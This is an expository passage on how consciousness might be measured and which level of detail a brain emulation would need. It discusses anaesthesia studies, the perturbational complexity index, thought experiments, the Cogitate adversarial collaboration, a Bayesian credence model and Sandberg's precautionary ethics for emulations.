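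Ketamine is a harder problem. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews an experiment in which people made unresponsive by ketamine later described vivid experiences, unlike people given propofol or xenon. If ketamine and propofol destabilise the cortex equally but only propofol reliably ends experience, instability doesn't screen off the drug, as in the second set of invented results. Instability may track responsiveness rather than consciousness. The macaques couldn't report their experiences, and Eisen's team used eye closure as a stand-in for losing consciousness. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* found that, in a single macaque, propofol cut the rate of large bursts of activity to about a tenth, while ketamine reduced it only slightly.

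Drugs that end experience in a similar way show what a brain must lose for experience to stop, but not how much detail it needs to have an experience. Anaesthesia also changes the finer levels. Kordas writes that strong input to the far dendrites of a pyramidal cell made the cell fire in awake mice, but no longer did so under anaesthesia. Someone who thinks dendrites are critical can therefore explain much of the same data. To separate the two views, researchers would need a brain in which the dendrites had disconnected but the large-scale pattern still looked awake, or the reverse.

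Luppi and colleagues report that stimulating the central thalamus of anaesthetised macaques reversed the large-scale changes in brain activity and restored arousal and responsiveness. The animals still had the anaesthetic in their brains, so its presence at the receptors wasn't enough to keep them unresponsive. This favours a level coarser than receptors, but it doesn't show which one, because the stimulation must also have altered spikes and dendrites.

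A 2018 study reported that xenon isotopes with nuclear spin anaesthetise mice less strongly than chemically near-identical isotopes without it. A result like this would be evidence that consciousness depends on a finer level if mice with the same large-scale activity still differed in consciousness.

### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors need a measure of consciousness for patients who can't respond, and the perturbational complexity index (PCI) is among the best-tested candidates. A magnetic pulse through the scalp stimulates a patch of cortex while electrodes record how the response spreads. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* sets out the calculation:

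1. Take the 300 milliseconds after the pulse and estimate which parts of the cortex responded, and when.
2. Write a table with a 1 for every place and time with a significant response, and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Compress the table, much as a computer compresses a file. The normalised size of the result is the PCI.

A response that stays local gives a table of mostly zeros, which compresses well. A response in which the whole cortex switches on and off together gives a table that also compresses well, because all the rows are the same. Only a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place scores high.

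Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, calibrated the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including sleepers and anaesthetised volunteers asked afterwards. A threshold of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states without error, partly because the team chose it using the same data. They then tested patients with brain injuries. The index was above the threshold in 36 of 38 patients who showed minimal signs of consciousness and in 9 of 43 who showed none. Those 9 might have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index might have been wrong.

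The index fits the evidence from ketamine better than instability does, because people who were unresponsive on the drug but later reported vivid experiences still had complex brain responses. That makes it a more promising M. It also works in rats, where *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* found that it collapsed under general anaesthesia.

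If an emulated brain had the same PCI as the original, this would be a useful check that simulated signals spread and interact as they do in an awake brain. It would be weak evidence of consciousness, because far cruder models can reproduce the difference in PCI between wakefulness and sleep or anaesthesia. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, simulated whole populations of neurons by their average activity, roughly level 3, and added the effects of drugs on receptors. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that the wake-like version of this model had a higher PCI than the versions that imitated sleep or anaesthesia, but cautions that the score can't be traced back to a particular molecular mechanism. If a matching score proved consciousness, this model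 would be conscious when "awake", and few people would accept that. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* even computes the index for neurons in a dish.

It is also unclear where to apply the pulse. A programmer could stimulate the simulated cortex and record its response. A supporter of IIT, which inspired the index, would want to disturb the processors instead and might expect a very different result. The calibration on 150 people can't show which choice is right, because in a person the cortex and the hardware are the same thing.

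### Conditions that never vary

All 150 people in the calibration study had neurons, dendrites, a metabolism and a living body. Their brains differed in state, but no brain in any of these experiments was conscious without being alive, or had the right spikes without dendrites. Comparing brains can't show whether consciousness depends on a condition they all share.

Bayes's rule shows how complete this limit is. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. On one, a certain pattern of activity is enough for consciousness. On the other, the pattern has to occur in living tissue. Both predict the same result for every living brain, say with probability 0.95. After one successful experiment, credence in the first theory is

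0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5

and it is still 0.5 after a thousand more. Better scanners would make no difference.

Some conditions can vary a little, as when injuries remove parts of the brain or paralysis removes most of the body's movements. Laboratories could vary the conditions much more with cultured tissue, neuromorphic chips or emulations. But researchers calibrate their measures on people, whose reports they trust, and the less a system resembles a person, the less reason they have to trust either its reports or the measures. This makes it hard to test whether life matters to consciousness, because the test would need systems whose consciousness is in dispute.

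### Replacing parts and asking

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a way round this in *Artificial You* (2019). Surgeons would replace a small part of a conscious person's brain with a chip and ask the person whether any experience was missing, for example from one side of the visual field. Chips of that kind could probably support consciousness if the person noticed no loss, and probably couldn't if experience disappeared and no improvement to the chip restored it. This test has an advantage over testing a complete machine because the report comes from a person whose brain is still mostly biological.

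David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel replied in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (2021) that the test has an "audience problem". People want such a test because they suspect that a chip might do a neuron's job without producing experience. But, as in Chalmers's replacement argument, a person with a well-made chip would give the same reports with or without experience, so the reports wouldn't reassure these sceptics. The test could still persuade people who, like Chalmers, already trust introspection under these conditions.

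A whole emulation makes the difficulty worse. If it faithfully reproduces the behaviour of someone who said they were conscious, it will almost certainly say so too, whether or not it feels anything. Schneider's other test, which she developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, looks for signs that a machine can grasp the idea of consciousness without having learned it from humans. An emulated adult can't take that test, because it remembers a lifetime of human talk about feelings.

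A report that something has changed would be more informative. Suppose engineers emulate the same woman at levels 4, 5 and 6, and the three versions agree on everything except colour. Only the level 4 version complains that colours look washed out, though it names them correctly. Some detail that level 5 includes and level 4 omits must affect whatever leads her to describe colours as vivid, so level 4 is too coarse to reproduce her behaviour. The missing detail might affect the experience itself or only her ability to judge it. Engineers could look for that detail by adding the missing mechanisms to the level 4 version one at a time, such as NMDA receptors in the visual areas, and seeing which one ends the complaint.

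But this works only where the levels differ in behaviour. If all three versions gave the same answers to everything, the cut-off would be at level 4 or coarser, and we couldn't tell from their reports whether the critical level was finer. Tests with the chips have the same limitation. If a patient says that half of her visual field has gone dark, the chip has sent different signals from the neurons it replaced. It therefore wasn't a perfect functional copy, and the failure may be an ordinary engineering fault.

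### Replaying a brain

Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum, in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), imagined a case where even the spikes stay the same. While a person has an experience, a device records the activity of every neuron. Later, the device stimulates each neuron to repeat its recorded activity exactly. The synapses between the neurons then stop working. The pattern of activity stays the same because the device was already driving every neuron, but the neurons no longer influence one another.

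If the person still has the experience, interaction between neurons isn't necessary for it. Presumably the person would then still have it if the neurons were moved to separate rooms and the replay were run there, which sounds absurd. If the experience is gone even though every neuron fires exactly as it did before, activity alone isn't enough.

Here, M is the complete pattern of spikes, and m is whatever makes each neuron fire. Most theories covered in this report imply that M doesn't screen off m. A supporter of IIT would say that the replay lacks causal structure. A computational functionalist would say that it lacks the computation, which includes what each neuron would have done if its inputs had been different. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that the functionalist's answer is strange, because it makes present experience depend on machinery that never has to act.

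The same question arises in practice for emulations. A computer could store every voltage from an hour of emulated life and then read the file back without calculating anything. Even if the file contained level 10 detail, it would lack the update rule that makes a model an emulation. The critical level could therefore depend on more than the amount of detail. Asking the person in the thought experiment would not settle the question, because the replay also drives the neurons that control speech.

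### Tests between rival theories

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. The largest so far is *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025. The consortium used functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes inside the head to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at clearly visible pictures.

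The results didn't support some of the predictions made by each theory's supporters. Supporters of IIT had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the team didn't find this. Supporters of the global workspace had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but this was mostly absent. The front of the brain also carried less information about some features of the pictures than the workspace's supporters had expected.

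These results are evidence about where and when conscious perception happens in the brain. They provide very little evidence about which level consciousness depends on, because the predictions concerned brain regions and sub-second timing, and every participant had the same kinds of neuron, dendrite and body. If the back of the cortex had stayed synchronised, a functionalist could have said that those areas were performing the relevant computation. The failed prediction doesn't show that causal structure is irrelevant, because it also depended on assumptions about anatomy.

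A more useful consequence of IIT may be that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it is able to fire, but not if it has been disabled. Researchers could disable some silent neurons with light and see whether experience changes while the pattern of activity stays the same. This would be a true screening-off test, with activity as M and the ability to fire as m. But the person's report could change only if activity changed somewhere, and then M would not have been held fixed. The experiment could still be worth doing, because a large change in reported experience with only a small change in activity would be surprising under most other theories.

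### A Bayesian model of the disagreement

Since no experiment has settled the matter, Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines evidence about a system with a person's uncertainty about which level is critical. They use their five kinds of description, from behaviour to the relation between organism and environment. If L* is the critical level, C₁ to C₅ mean that the system has what theories at each level require, and E is the evidence, then

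P(C | E) = Σ P(L* = i) × P(Cᵢ | E)

The first factor is the credence that level i is the critical one, and the second is the probability that the system meets that level's requirements. The evidence consists of 37 indicators, such as metacognition or regulation of the body's internal state. The levels are linked in a chain, so evidence about one affects the others. By default, a system that meets one level's requirements has an 80 per cent chance of meeting those of the next coarser level, and a system that doesn't has a 20 per cent chance.

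The first figure was 100 per cent in an earlier, stricter version. Chandaria's team dropped that assumption because patients with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious and have all the right internal processes, but can't move even their eyes and so show none of the right behaviour.

The team illustrated the model with made-up indicator readings.

| System | Equal credence in all five levels | 80 per cent on the two coarsest | 80 per cent on the two finest |
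|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, generous reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The language model's result depends heavily on the starting credences. It is almost exactly the total credence in the two coarsest levels, which is 0.4 in the first column and 0.8 in the second. In the calculation, the system almost certainly satisfies those two levels and almost certainly fails the other three, so the result mostly repeats the user's own opinion about levels. A sceptical reading of the same system gives 0.005 under equal credences.

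A faithful brain emulation on an ordinary computer might not score much higher. If it satisfied the two coarsest levels and failed the rest, equal credences would again give about 0.4, though a good virtual body might raise this a little. A level 10 emulation would score nearly the same as a level 4 emulation because both count as computation. The model therefore can't help in choosing between the roadmap's levels.

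It can't identify the critical level either, because Chandaria and colleagues assume that evidence about a system doesn't bear on which level is critical, so P(L* = i) stays the same whatever the indicators show. They do expect people to revise those credences in light of arguments and new findings, and they think the locked-in patients are already evidence against the behavioural level. They also point to an alternative by Tim Bayne and colleagues, in which researchers start with clear cases, look for tests that agree with one another, and extend those tests step by step to less familiar systems. That approach lets evidence change the account of consciousness, although extending the tests from living patients to an emulation would be a very large step.

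### Sandberg's precautionary rule

Laboratories will probably have to decide how to treat emulated animals before anyone knows which level consciousness depends on. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed the "principle of assuming the most", under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. He thought that being cruel to an emulation that suffers would be worse than being kind to one that feels nothing. Under this principle, an emulated mouse would get the same protection as a real laboratory mouse, including pain relief. That might even be easier to provide in software, where a programmer could block the activity that underlies pain without a drug's side effects.

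The rule would make the cut-off harder to find, because finding it requires many runs, with faulty models, simulated injuries and the same brain at several levels of detail. If a team ran 10,000 copies of a mouse, it would have to treat them like 10,000 mice under the rule. A team that thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the copies could feel might prefer to weight the harm by that probability, which would make the runs equivalent to 500 mice. This weighting would allow experiments that the rule forbids, but the team would have to estimate the probability, and in the Bayesian model that estimate depends mostly on the opinions people start with.

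Pausing, copying or deleting a faulty emulation of a person would raise the same questions as doing so to a person, and a project might have to keep every failed version running or in storage. Chandaria and colleagues warn that wrongly attributing consciousness to AI systems in general could divert resources from humans and animals, and make the systems harder to monitor or test for safety.

The rule is also meant for treating emulations that already exist, and it would be dangerous to rely on when deciding whether to become one. The scanning method in the roadmap starts with a dead brain. For someone considering an early death in order to be scanned, the cautious assumption is instead that the emulation might feel nothing.
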